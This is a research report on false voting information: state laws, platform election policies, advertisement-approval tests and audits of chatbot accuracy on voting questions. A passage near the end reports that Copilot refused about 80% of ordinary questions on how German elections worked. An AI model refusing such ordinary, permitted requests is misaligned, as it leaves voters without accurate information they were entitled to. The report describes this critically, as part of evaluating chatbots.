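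The other four objections concern how Minnesota wrote its law, so the sender of a false date could raise them too. Legislators could answer three of them by leaving enforcement to public prosecutors, no longer allowing orders that forbid speech in advance, and extending the law to lies that invite people to vote illegally. They could answer the fourth by requiring proof that a voter relied on the lie, but prosecutors would then have to find someone who believed the message and lost a vote because of it. Without that requirement, the state would have to persuade a court that it needs to punish the attempt because a correction may not reach voters before the polls close.

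## What do social media platforms forbid, and do they enforce it?

Meta, YouTube, TikTok and X all prohibit false information about when, where and how to vote and about who may vote. Most of them have kept these rules longer than their rules against false claims of election fraud. But they have enforced them inconsistently. When researchers submitted ads with false voting instructions between 2022 and 2024, the companies approved anywhere from none to all of them, depending on the platform and the country.

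Platforms can forbid more than states can, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. They also do not have to prove what a sender knew.

### What the four companies forbid

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, removes misinformation about "the dates, locations, times and methods for voting". Its policy page, *Misinformation*, also lists false claims about who can vote, whether a vote will count and what documents a voter must bring. The rule also covers some claims that could frighten people away, such as "false or unverified" reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents are at a polling place. An unverified report may be true, so Meta could remove an accurate warning under this rule.

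Meta says on the same page that it has no blanket ban on misinformation because it could never list every false claim, since facts change and people know different things. However, it does provide a list for voting. This supports the view that falsehoods about voting procedures are unusually easy to define, although Meta also lists specific false claims about vaccines.

YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* forbid content "aiming to mislead voters about the time, place, means, or eligibility requirements for voting". They also forbid false claims that could materially discourage voting. YouTube gives three examples of voter suppression: telling viewers that they can vote by text message, telling them that only people over 50 can vote in an election, and giving them the wrong election date.

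TikTok's guidelines of September 2025, which appear in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), forbid misinformation about how, when and where to vote or register, who can vote, election procedures and election results. TikTok announced that it would replace these guidelines on September 24, 2026, according to *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page that tracks changes to them. Two weeks after that date, TikTok (2026) said in a statement about South Africa's local elections that it removes false information about how and when to vote.

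X's *Civic Integrity* (2025) covers false or misleading information about voting procedures, requirements and dates, and misleading claims about closed polling places or long lines. It also covers misleading claims that "cause confusion" about election law or officials' actions. That wording could apply to a good deal of ordinary political argument.

The table compares the policies on the points where they differ most.

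| Company | Does intent matter for a false voting date? | Exceptions in the election rule | Usual response | Specific rule on false election results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | None listed | Removal | None listed |
| YouTube | Unclear | Satire, news, education and public interest | Removal, usually with a warning the first time | None listed |
| TikTok (September 2025) | No | None listed | Removal | Yes |
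| X | No | None listed | A note written by users | None listed |

TikTok's guidelines apply to harmful misinformation "no matter the intent of the person posting it". Meta asks whether a false claim is likely to interfere with people's ability to vote. YouTube's phrase "aiming to mislead" suggests that motive matters, but its example of an incorrect voting date does not mention motive. The mail-ballot graphic that Democratic Party affiliates shared by mistake in 2020 would therefore break Meta's and TikTok's rules, but it is unclear whether it would break YouTube's. A rule that ignores intent is easier to apply, because moderators rarely have evidence of motive.

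Exceptions matter because a warning about a false flyer often has to show the flyer. YouTube may allow a video that reports, disputes or satirizes a falsehood, if the context is clear. It may also make exceptions for campaign speeches, which could leave a candidate's false voting instruction online. TikTok's general misinformation rule allows documentary and educational content that reports on or condemns a falsehood. Meta and X have no similar exception in their voting rules, so a moderator has to judge whether a local news station can post a picture of a false flyer.

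### How the rules developed after 2016

In November 2016, Twitter (now X) at first found that the vote-by-text meme Douglass Mackey had spread broke none of its rules. The Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project's *Civic Engagement and Internet Platforms* (2021) calls that year's election a turning point in how the public saw social media companies. The companies then faced four years of criticism over disinformation and foreign interference, and adopted new policies before the 2020 election.

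Facebook's *Helping to Protect the US 2020 Elections* (2020) dates the company's first measure, a fact-checking program, to December 2016. Twitter followed with a civic integrity policy in 2018, according to Misbar's *Twitter Introduces New Misinformation Policy Ahead of US Midterm Elections* (2022). Axios' *YouTube adjusts line on political misinformation* (2020) reported that YouTube said in February 2020 it would remove videos that lied about the mechanics of an election, but that it remained reluctant to act against political falsehoods more broadly.

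Facebook (2020) prohibited "explicit and implicit misrepresentation" of voting dates, locations, times and methods, even by politicians. Meta's current rule omits the word "implicit", which could have covered Richard Hasen's example of a message telling people to bring identification where the law does not require it. By 2022 Facebook had also replaced "misrepresentation" with "misinformation". Schroeder and colleagues could not tell what difference the company intended, but "misinformation" more clearly covers an honest mistake.

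The Election Integrity Partnership compared the policies of 15 platforms in 2020. Its analysts rated a policy "comprehensive" if it used direct language and covered a whole category, and "non-comprehensive" if it was vague or covered only part of the subject. Seven platforms addressed procedural interference, participation interference and fraud in some way: Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, Pinterest, Nextdoor, TikTok and Snapchat. Another seven had no election rules: Parler, Gab, Discord, WhatsApp, Telegram, Reddit and Twitch. The analysts could not tell whether Facebook's rules applied to Instagram, which it owned.

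In August 2020, none of the platforms had a clear rule on delegitimization, the category that includes false claims of a stolen election. By late October, Facebook, Twitter, Pinterest, Nextdoor and TikTok had all introduced one. Twitter, for example, announced in September that it would label or remove false information intended to undermine confidence in an election. Several companies already had rules on voting procedure but added rules on delegitimization only in the last weeks of the campaign.

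### Which rules survived

Schroeder and colleagues counted five kinds of election misinformation that YouTube prohibited in 2022. By March 2026 YouTube's policy listed three: voter suppression, false claims about candidates' eligibility, and encouragement to interfere with an election. YouTube had dropped its rules on hacked materials and on false claims of widespread fraud in past US presidential elections.

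YouTube stopped removing those fraud claims in June 2023. In a statement quoted by MakeUseOf, it said that removal could curtail political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence". YouTube's *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* said the rules on the time, place, means and eligibility requirements of voting would stay. A 2024 version of its *Elections misinformation policies* still barred some false fraud claims about German elections, but that rule was also gone by March 2026.

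X made a similar choice after Elon Musk bought the company. In 2022 Twitter's policy had a category for misleading information about election outcomes. In August 2023 X announced that it would focus on content that could "intimidate or deceive people into surrendering their right to participate" and avoid "censoring political debate". This is close to Hasen's distinction between lies that deprive people of their votes and lies that affect how they vote. X's November 2025 policy has no category for election outcomes.

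X kept its rule against disinformation about voting procedure but weakened its enforcement. Its *Civic integrity policy* (2023) forbade such posts and promised to label them. *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy* (Sifaoui, 2025) reports that the 2025 version replaced routine labels with Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and rate. X now reserves its own label, which hides a post from searches and timelines, for "critical escalations".

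A user who reports a false polling place on X is asking other users to write a note. X publishes the note only if enough contributors with different perspectives rate it helpful. Even then, the post stays up and its reach does not change. One advantage of using notes to correct voting dates is that people of every party can agree on the date. But notes are poorly suited to correcting a local falsehood on Election Day, because few contributors are likely to see it in time.

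Meta kept its ban on false voting information when it changed its policies in January 2025. It replaced its US fact-checking program with Community Notes, according to Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*. The program had dealt with false claims that Meta did not remove, so ending it mattered more for claims of a stolen election than for false voting dates. In February 2026, ahead of the midterms, Meta (2026) said it was still enforcing its policies on inaccurate information about when, where and how to vote.

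TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) banned misinformation about both voting procedures and final results. TikTok (2024) banned misinformation that might lead to voter interference, but misinformation that could hinder an informed choice might only be kept out of recommendations. The guidelines of September 2025 also banned misinformation about both procedures and results. In October 2026 the company still prohibited content that encouraged unlawful disruption of election outcomes, according to The Citizen's *TikTok, IEC unveil Election Centre to tackle misinformation*.

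Rules against falsehoods about voting procedures have therefore lasted longer than rules against fraud claims at YouTube and X. The same is broadly true of Meta, which had never removed most fraud claims but still weakened its response to them. X has kept its rule on voting procedures but largely stopped enforcing it.

### How researchers tested enforcement

Global Witness, a campaign group that investigates technology companies and environmental harm, tested whether platforms would accept advertisements that broke their own election rules. Platforms review advertisements before running them, so the researchers could do this without misleading voters. They submitted false advertisements scheduled for a later date, waited for a decision, and withdrew them before anyone could see them.

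In October 2022, Global Witness and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research team at New York University, ran the largest US test. They submitted ten ads in English and ten in Spanish to each of three platforms. Half contained false election information and half tried to discredit the election. The researchers targeted the ads at five closely contested states, did not declare them as political and did not complete the identity checks that Facebook and YouTube require for election ads.

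TikTok bans all political advertising, but it approved 90% of the test advertisements containing false election information, including some with the wrong election day, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*. It rejected only the two that said voters had to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Global Witness' *Facebook and TikTok fail to block deceptive ads* reports that another approved advertisement claimed votes cast in the primaries would automatically count in the midterms.

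Facebook's decisions varied with the language and the account. When the researchers used a UK account, Facebook approved three of the ten English advertisements and two of the ten Spanish ones. Two days later, with a US account, it approved two in English and five in Spanish. Both times it accepted English advertisements about a changed election date and rejected the Spanish ones.

YouTube rejected half of the advertisements within a day and the rest within a few days, and banned the channel that hosted them. But it approved every advertisement in a similar test the group was running in Brazil at the same time.

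The table shows how many advertisements each company approved in these and later tests. A dash means the sources report no result for that platform.

| Test | Advertisements submitted to each platform | TikTok | Facebook | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, August to October 2022 | Not stated | – | All | All | – |
| United States, October 2022 | 20 | 18 | 5, then 7 in a repeat | 0 | – |
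| India, February and March 2024 | 48 | – | – | 48 | – |
| Ireland, May 2024 | 16 | 16 | – | 2 | 0 |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | Not stated | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| United States, October 2024 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | – |

For the Indian test, Global Witness worked with the digital rights group Access Now. Their *Votes will not be counted* (2024) describes advertisements in English, Hindi and Telugu, some of which gave false information about the voting age. Others told women they could vote by text message, TIME reported. In India, voters must go to a polling place.

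Before the European Parliament elections, Global Witness tested social media platforms in Ireland with advertisements containing election disinformation. One advertisement claimed that disease had forced the authorities to close every polling station and told people to vote online, according to Global Witness' *TikTok performed worst in new test of social media platforms* (2024). The group complained to the European Union, whose Digital Services Act requires large platforms to reduce risks to elections. TikTok promised new practices. Six months later, before Ireland's general election, the group tested TikTok again and reported the result in *TikTok is still failing to catch blatant election disinformation ads in Ireland* (2024).

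Global Witness reported that in the United Kingdom, TikTok and YouTube rejected all the test advertisements or suspended the accounts. In the US test of October 2024, Facebook approved one advertisement, which said that only people with a valid driver's license could vote (Oremus, 2024). Global Witness concluded that the companies, especially Facebook, had improved since 2022 (Fortune, 2024). With only eight advertisements, though, one decision changes a company's score by 12.5 percentage points.

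All of these tests were done before Meta's January 2025 changes and X's new November 2025 policy, so they cannot show how either change affected enforcement.

### Why the tests use false voting instructions

A company cannot easily defend running an advertisement that tells people to vote by text message, because the statement is plainly false and the company's own policy may use it as an example of what it forbids. Claims that an election was rigged would lead to arguments about what counts as opinion.

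None of the companies' reported replies defended the test advertisements as acceptable. Meta objected in 2022 that the sample was very small and did not represent the number of political advertisements it reviews, and it made much the same point in 2024. After the Irish test, TikTok agreed that all 16 advertisements broke its rules. It said that its automated systems had correctly identified them, but a human moderator had then approved them by mistake.

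YouTube approved all 48 Indian advertisements for publication. It replied that the researchers had withdrawn them before its later checks, according to ThePrint's *YouTube okayed ads with polls disinfo, report finds*. This objection is reasonable, because YouTube took several days to reject all the advertisements in the 2022 US test, so its first approval was not always final. But an advertisement scheduled for the eve of an election could reach many voters before a later check caught it.

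A clear rule also does not ensure consistent enforcement. In the tests, YouTube rejected every advertisement in the United States and accepted every one in Brazil, although its ban on false voting methods was equally clear in both countries. Facebook treated the same false date differently in English and Spanish. Differences in staffing, language skills and the attention a company gives to an election are more likely explanations than uncertainty about what the rule means.

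The tests combined false claims about when, where and how to vote with other content, so their overall results do not measure enforcement against those claims alone. Inquirer's *TikTok, FB approve ads with US elections disinfo, study says* reported that the eight advertisements tested in October 2024 included threats against election workers and incitement to violence against a candidate. In the 2022 US test, ten of the twenty advertisements contained false election information and the other ten tried to discredit the election. TikTok rejected two advertisements, both about a false voting requirement, so it appears to have approved eight of the ten with false election information and all ten that tried to discredit the election.

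When a company approves an advertisement with a false voting method, its review has failed, but a rejection does not show that it noticed the falsehood. TikTok, for example, is supposed to reject all political advertisements, true or false. In October 2024 YouTube rejected four of the eight advertisements outright and paused the researchers' account until they provided further verification, so it may have blocked the rest because it did not know who had placed them. To find out whether reviewers can recognize a false date, researchers would also have to submit advertisements with the correct date from the same accounts.

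### What the tests miss

Most false voting information on social media appears outside advertisements. Anyone can post a wrong polling place for free, and platforms do not give ordinary posts the same review before publication that they give advertisements, so a company that rejects every false advertisement may still miss the same claim in a neighborhood group. TikTok runs automated checks on posts before they appear, but it removes content without human review only when the violation is especially clear, such as nudity. It usually sends misinformation to specialist moderators.

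The testers also chose obvious falsehoods. A reviewer anywhere can learn that Americans do not vote by text message, but would need a county's current list of polling places to catch an advertisement that sends one precinct to last year's location. Platforms would probably be worse at catching such local errors than the falsehoods in these tests.

Meta blocks new political advertisements during the final week of a US campaign because, it says, there may be too little time to contest new claims. Advertisements that have already run are exempt, and the block can work only if Meta recognizes an advertisement as political. The ones that Facebook approved in 2022 came from accounts that had never declared them political.

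The tests do not cover private messages, phone calls or ordinary text messages. Calls and texts carried the false polling-place information in Guelph in 2011 and Fulton County in 2026, and no platform's policy could have stopped them.

The companies' own figures don show how much false voting information they miss. Facebook (2020) reported removing more than 265,000 pieces of US content under its voter interference rules that year, which shows that it enforced them on a large scale. TikTok removed about 90,000 videos in South Africa between January and March 2026 and said it had found more than 99% of them before anyone reported them, but that percentage covers only videos it removed. The total also combines election falsehoods with other misinformation and misleading AI-generated content, so it doesn't show how many videos gave a false voting date.

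California passed a law requiring platforms to report in more detail on how they handled particular categories of content, but X sued, and federal courts found those requirements unconstitutional. TikTok left the categories out of the report it submitted to the state in April 2026.

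## How accurate are chatbots when voters ask how to vote?

Chatbots correctly answer most questions about when, where and how to vote, but some of their mistakes could cause a person to lose their vote. In a test of six chatbots in June 2026, 12% of the English answers were outdated or wrong. In a test of seven chatbots in October, the figure was 13.9%. Answers in Spanish were worse, and many answers with no false statements left out something the voter needed.

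A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own product, and usually only the person who asked reads it, unlike a social media user's false post, which other people can see and report. Researchers look for mistakes in chatbot answers with audits, in which they put set questions to a chatbot and score its responses. They usually compare each response with a reference answer, which is the correct answer according to official sources.

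### The AI Democracy Projects test

*Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) describes a test of five AI models at Columbia University in January 2024. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news organization Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, brought together more than 40 election officials, AI specialists, journalists and other experts for the test. They put 26 questions each to Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, which gave them 130 answers to judge.

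Teams of two to six people checked the answers, using the officials' own knowledge and internet searches, and then voted on each one. An answer counted as inaccurate if more than half the team thought it gave "misleading or untrue information". It counted as harmful if a majority thought, for example, that it interfered with a person's access to their rights.

The teams found 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased. GPT-4 did best, with 19% of its answers inaccurate. Claude was inaccurate nearly half the time, and the other three models more than 60% of the time.

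These error rates cover more than voting procedure, because some questions concerned vote counting, claims of fraud in Georgia, or whether a voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas. With only 26 answers per model, one verdict changes a model's score by nearly four percentage points. The experts could also see which model had written each answer, so a company's reputation may have influenced some of their judgments.

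One team asked five models, "How do I register to vote in Nevada?", and all five got it wrong. Nevada lets people register on Election Day, but four of the answers left this out and gave a cutoff weeks before the election. Llama 2 mentioned same-day registration but wrongly added that voters needed proof of residency, when a driver's license or other ID was enough. Nevada's secretary of state, Francisco Aguilar, took part in the test and said that anyone who relied on such an answer close to the election "would have never voted". Nevada does have an earlier deadline for people who register by mail, so some of the models may have applied that deadline to voters it didn't cover.

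Seven teams also asked where to vote in a particular zip code. For 19121, a mostly Black neighborhood in North Philadelphia, Gemini answered that no voting precinct in the United States had that code. The experts unanimously judged this answer harmful. A resident would take it to mean that there was nowhere nearby to vote, though it may be literally true, since election offices do not generally number precincts by zip code.

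GPT-4 handled the zip code questions best because it linked to official resources instead of trying to list polling places. Gemini often produced long lists of addresses, and its answers were inaccurate for six of the seven zip codes.

### Meta's objection

The experts used the models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which developers use to build models into their own products. The public normally uses a finished chatbot, which may have extra instructions, web search or election notices.

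Meta's spokesperson said that testing through an API made the results "meaningless". He said that voters would use the company's Meta AI chatbot, and that most of its responses to the same questions referred people to state election authorities. Angwin and colleagues replied that voters might use these models without knowing it, because other companies build apps and websites on them. For example, Perplexity Labs and Poe both offered chatbots that ran on Llama 2. Angwin and colleagues also acknowledged that the model developers' own chatbots might have done better or worse.

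Meta was right that the test could not show what Meta AI's users would see. But safeguards in Meta's own app would not help a voter who got a false deadline from another company's app built on Meta's model. The difference between using a company's own app and using its model through an API matters most for referrals to official sources. In February 2024, Anthropic introduced a pop-up that directed voters to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information site, but said it would not appear for people using Claude through the API.

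### Other evidence from 2024

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, asked five major chatbots about voting with a disability. More than a third of the answers included false information, such as wrong registration deadlines, and a quarter could have discouraged or prevented someone from voting. These questions are hard to answer because the voter needs the exceptions as well as the general rule, as with the Texas limits on voting by mail.

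*Inaccuracies, omissions, and bullshit* (Jang, McGregor and Neill, 2026) audited ChatGPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, using answers from the last two weeks before the 2024 election. The paper concluded that the model largely failed to provide accurate and reliable information. Besides inaccuracies, it identified omissions, hedging and "bullshit", philosophers' term for talk that shows no concern for whether it is true. A vague answer may be useless to a voter even if it says nothing false about voting procedures.

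The best-known chatbot error of that year concerned a deadline for candidates. After Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024, Grok, the chatbot on X, wrongly told users it was too late to put a new candidate on the ballot in nine states. In August the secretaries of state of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote to Elon Musk, X's owner, asking him to have Grok send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the national association of secretaries of state. X later had Grok send them to Vote.gov, the federal government's voting site.

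Grok's answer could have persuaded people that they had no chance to vote for Biden's replacement. It was not an ordinary falsehood about voting procedure, because believing it would not have made anyone miss a deadline to register or return a ballot.

### No errors in early 2026

The States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works on elections, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results. Its first round, in September and October 2025, covered three questions in six states: how to register, when the primary was and when the general election was. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reported factual errors in 6.9% of Google's 216 responses and 8.2% of ChatGPT's 281.

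In January and February 2026 the researchers collected another 402 responses. They used a wider set of questions, including how to vote by mail and who was running for governor, but covered only Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. They found no factual errors.

There are reasons to be cautious about the zero. The second round left out Nevada, whose registration rules had caused a lot of trouble in 2024. Also, around February 2, during the test, Google began replacing many of its election summaries with a nine-word notice and a list of links, which can't give a voter the wrong date. At least 79 of the 402 responses, about a fifth, took this form.

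ChatGPT also made no errors, and Google's change did not affect it, so the improvement on basic questions is probably real. But the researchers asked about facts that official websites display prominently, such as election dates, and most voters could have found the answers with an ordinary search.

### A harder test in ten states

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies disinformation and extremism. The researchers asked each model 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, which produced 1,800 answers. They used the free versions with web search turned on.

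The researchers wrote reference answers that included everything a voter would need, such as deadlines, exceptions and upcoming changes in the law. A language model then compared each chatbot answer with the reference and flagged possible problems, and a team of seven analysts made the final decisions.

The study found that 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong for other reasons. Results varied widely between models.

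| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Fall in Spanish, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 64% | More than 20 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | More than 20 |

Some of the mistakes were basic. Muse Spark twice gave the date of Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3. DeepSeek gave 2025 as the current election cycle in 36 responses. Several models suggested that anyone could return another voter's ballot, which is a crime in some states.

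ISD chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or disputes over elections, so chatbots would probably score better across the whole country. The researchers asked each question only once, and a model can give different answers to the same question. They reached five of the models through APIs but had to question Muse Spark by hand in Meta's chatbot, so its score is not directly comparable with the others.

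The same study included leading questions based on false or disputed claims, such as allegations of tampering with voter rolls. The models rejected the claims in 91% of their English answers. Similarly, in the 2024 test, the only question that all five models answered to every expert's satisfaction came from an imagined user who feared that the 2020 election had been stolen.

A false deadline is easier to define than a false claim about a stolen election, but it can still be hard for a chatbot to avoid. Journalists and fact-checkers have written thousands of articles about the 2020 election, while the current rule for correcting a ballot in Arizona may appear on only a few official pages.

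### Rules that had changed

Several of the worst results came from questions about rules that states or courts had recently changed. In Arizona, officials check the signature on a mail ballot envelope. If they can't verify it, the voter has a few days to confirm that it is theirs. Every model except Gemini gave the deadline as five business days after Election Day. A temporary law had changed it to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026.

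Under the old rule of five business days, the deadline for the election of November 3, 2026 would have been Tuesday, November 10, but the real deadline was Sunday, November 8. A voter who trusted the old rule and called the county on Monday would have been too late. Nearly all the models made the same mistake, so de la Fuente and colleagues suspected that the cause was the difficulty of finding current information, not a weakness in one company's model.

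Pennsylvania voters are supposed to write the date on the outer envelope of a mail ballot. In 2025, a court ruled that officials cannot reject an otherwise valid ballot just because that date is missing or wrong. When researchers asked whether voters would be told about mistakes on their ballots, all six models gave the old rule in at least one language.

The Pennsylvania error is less dangerous than Arizona's for someone who has not yet voted, since believing it only makes them more careful to write the date. But it could mislead someone who has already mailed an undated ballot into assuming it won't count. An audit that scores both answers as "outdated" does not show this difference.

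Many chatbot answers about Minnesota listed only registered Minnesota voters and notaries as eligible witnesses for an absentee ballot. Since a change in 2024, any US citizen aged 18 or older can be a witness. A student living out of state might give up on voting after reading such an answer, even if they have a roommate who could sign.

The wording of the question also affected whether chatbots explained the full rule. Utah asks mail voters for four digits from an identification document, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them if the signature matched. When researchers asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers explained the exception. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained the exception. Voters usually ask the broad question because they don't know the rule exists.

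### Spanish answers

Across the six models, 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 16 percentage points fewer than in English. The share of outdated or wrong answers was 18% in Spanish and 12% in English. Most of the gap arose because the Spanish answers more often gave the main rule without the deadline, exception or alternative that the voter needed.

The models did especially badly when asked in Spanish whether people could vote by mail. Only 42% of those answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points below the English figure. Some answers also translated election terms too literally and confused polling places with county election offices, which could lead a voter to take a ballot to the wrong building.

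The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, so length does not explain the difference in accuracy. A state's English score did not predict its Spanish score. In Minnesota, accuracy fell from 77% in English to 50% in Spanish.

Web search may be part of the explanation. Answers that cited no sources were usually incomplete in both languages, but especially in Spanish, where fewer than one in ten was complete. For these answers, the models seem to have relied on their training instead of looking up the current rule. De la Fuente and colleagues argued that the companies should work on Spanish separately rather than expect general improvements in their models to close the gap.

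### Tests before the November 2026 election

Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy, tested seven chatbots and AI search tools with real voters' questions in October 2026. It found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The errors in 5.9% of the answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

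On these questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by mail that were later than the real ones. Giving a deadline that is too late is worse than giving one that is too early, because the voter thinks there is still time to register.

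Anthropic raised an objection similar to Meta's from 2024. It told NPR that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API responses with those on Claude's website and found similar results. That is a better answer than Angwin and colleagues could give in 2024, although the comparison was an internal IFPG study.

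Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reported much higher error rates after testing four chatbots in May 2026 with more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The study covered politics more broadly, so that figure is not an error rate for voting instructions.

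Just before the election, Forum AI released a study of eight models in which almost 40% of answers about elections contained an error. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reported that the models did worse on voting logistics than on candidates. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, gave November 3 as the last day to request a mail ballot in Pennsylvania, when the deadline was a week earlier. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) pointed out that AFP did not report how many questions Forum AI asked or how it scored the answers. This makes the 40% figure hard to compare with IFPG's.

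It is also unclear how many voters saw such answers. AFP cited a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look for election information. Pew Research Center found in October that only 8% of US voters had used a chatbot for this, according to *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026). The surveys probably asked about different things. Someone who reads an AI summary at the top of a Google search may not think of that as using a chatbot.

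### Why the figures do not show a trend

The table shows why the audits' figures are not evidence of a trend in chatbot accuracy. In date order, they seem to show that chatbots went from getting half their answers wrong in 2024 to making no errors in early 2026, and then got worse again.

| Audit | Date | Questions | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angwin and colleagues | January 2024 | 26 on voting, counting and fraud | APIs | 51% inaccurate |
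| CDT | 2024 | Voting with a disability | Not stated | More than a third with false information |
| States United, first round | Autumn 2025 | Three basic questions in six states | Public products | 6.9% and 8.2% with an error |
| States United, second round | Early 2026 | A wider set in three states | Public products | No errors |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | 15 for each of ten states | Mostly APIs | 12% outdated or wrong in English |
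| IFPG, reported by NPR | October 2026 | Voting logistics | Partly APIs | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate |

The two tests differ most in their questions. States United asked when elections were, while ISD asked how to fix a signature or change an address after the deadline. A model could answer every question in the first test correctly and still fail many in the second. The choice of states also affects the results. In ISD's test, 28% of answers about Ohio were outdated or wrong, compared with 7% for Georgia.

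The researchers also tested different products. The version of Claude tested in January 2024 could not search the web for current rules, while the models in ISD's test could. Without search, a model can only draw on its training data, which may predate a change in state law. Chatbots have therefore probably improved since 2024, but the audits do not show by how much.

To measure a trend, researchers would have to repeatedly ask the same products the same questions and update the reference answers whenever the rules changed. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) came closer to this design. The researchers gave 12 models a structured survey of more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November 2024 to see how answers changed when companies updated the models. Nobody seems to have done the same for voting procedure from 2024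 to 2026.

### Is an incomplete answer a false one?

The audits also define errors differently. Suppose a Nevada voter asks how to register and a chatbot answers, "You can register by mail up to 28 days before the election." The statement is true but leaves out that the voter can also register on Election Day. The experts in the 2024 test would probably have called it inaccurate, because their definition of inaccuracy included misleading information. ISD would probably have called it incomplete. States United might have too, but it would have found no factual error.

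Chatbots' measured failure rate can vary several-fold depending on what counts as a failure. In ISD's English test, 6% of answers were wrong, 12% were wrong or outdated, and 29% were wrong, outdated or incomplete. A newspaper could accurately report any of these figures as the rate at which chatbots fail voters.

Experts rating the same answer did not always agree. In January 2024, a majority of the team judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate, but 63% were judged inaccurate by at least one expert. So some experts, but not a majority, found about 16 answers inaccurate. The teams found harm and bias even harder to judge.

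Reports about audits can confuse missing answers with wrong ones. The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses across the country. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reported that the chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in 48% of the time. Wilkins's article about the test carried the subheading "A nearly 48-percent error rate," but that figure counts guides that named no district, not guides that named the wrong one. When the chatbots did name a district, Wilkins reported, they got it wrong 22% of the time.

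The claim that procedural falsehoods are easy to define applies better to wrong dates than to omissions. Experts can easily agree that November 4 was the wrong date for the election, but they find it harder to agree on how much a chatbot must say about registration to avoid misleading voters. State laws mostly don't raise this problem because they punish false statements by people who mean to interfere with voting. A company that wants its chatbot to be useful still has to decide which exceptions to include in an answer, even though leaving one out wouldn't break such a law.

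A complete answer can also be too long to help. In the 2024 test, inaccurate answers were longer on average than accurate ones, partly because models added details nobody had asked for and got some of them wrong. One practical standard would be to include any fact that would change what the voter does next. An answer about Nevada would then have to mention Election Day registration, but it would not need to explain every form of ID.

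### Sending voters to official sources

A chatbot can avoid some of these problems by giving a short answer and a link to the state or county election office. That office usually enforces the deadlines it publishes, so it has the best reason to keep its page correct.

In States United's second round, ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 39.4% of its responses. Google's written summaries did so 55.6% of the time, and its lists of links came with no text that could recommend one. When researchers asked for the closest polling place, ChatGPT mentioned a state site in 88.2% of responses and Google's summaries did so every time, because neither product could answer without the voter's address. Both referred people to state sites less often when they could produce an answer themselves, even one that might be out of date.

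According to *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026), OpenAI was working with the nonprofit Democracy Works to supply accurate voting information, while Anthropic showed Claude's users a banner directing them to TurboVote, which Democracy Works runs. Prem and Kshirsagar found no published policy on how Meta's chatbot should handle questions about voting. They compared the companies' policies but did not test whether those policies worked.

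A banner linking to an official source can help even when the chatbot's answer is wrong, but a voter who has just read a clear deadline may see no reason to click it. Tests run through the API would miss a banner that appears only on the company's website, so they may underestimate how often voters see an official source.

A company can also block election questions. AlgorithmWatch found that Microsoft's Copilot blocked about 80% of questions about how the elections worked during German state elections in 2024. Only about 5% to 10% of the answers it did give had clear factual errors. Blocking prevents false answers, but it also withholds correct ones from people who may not know where else to look.

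Linking to official sources does not guarantee a correct answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models in ISD's test, although government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's. Official websites can also contain old pages and documents that chatbots treat as current. ISD therefore advised election offices to remove or archive outdated material and to regularly check chatbots' answers about their rules.

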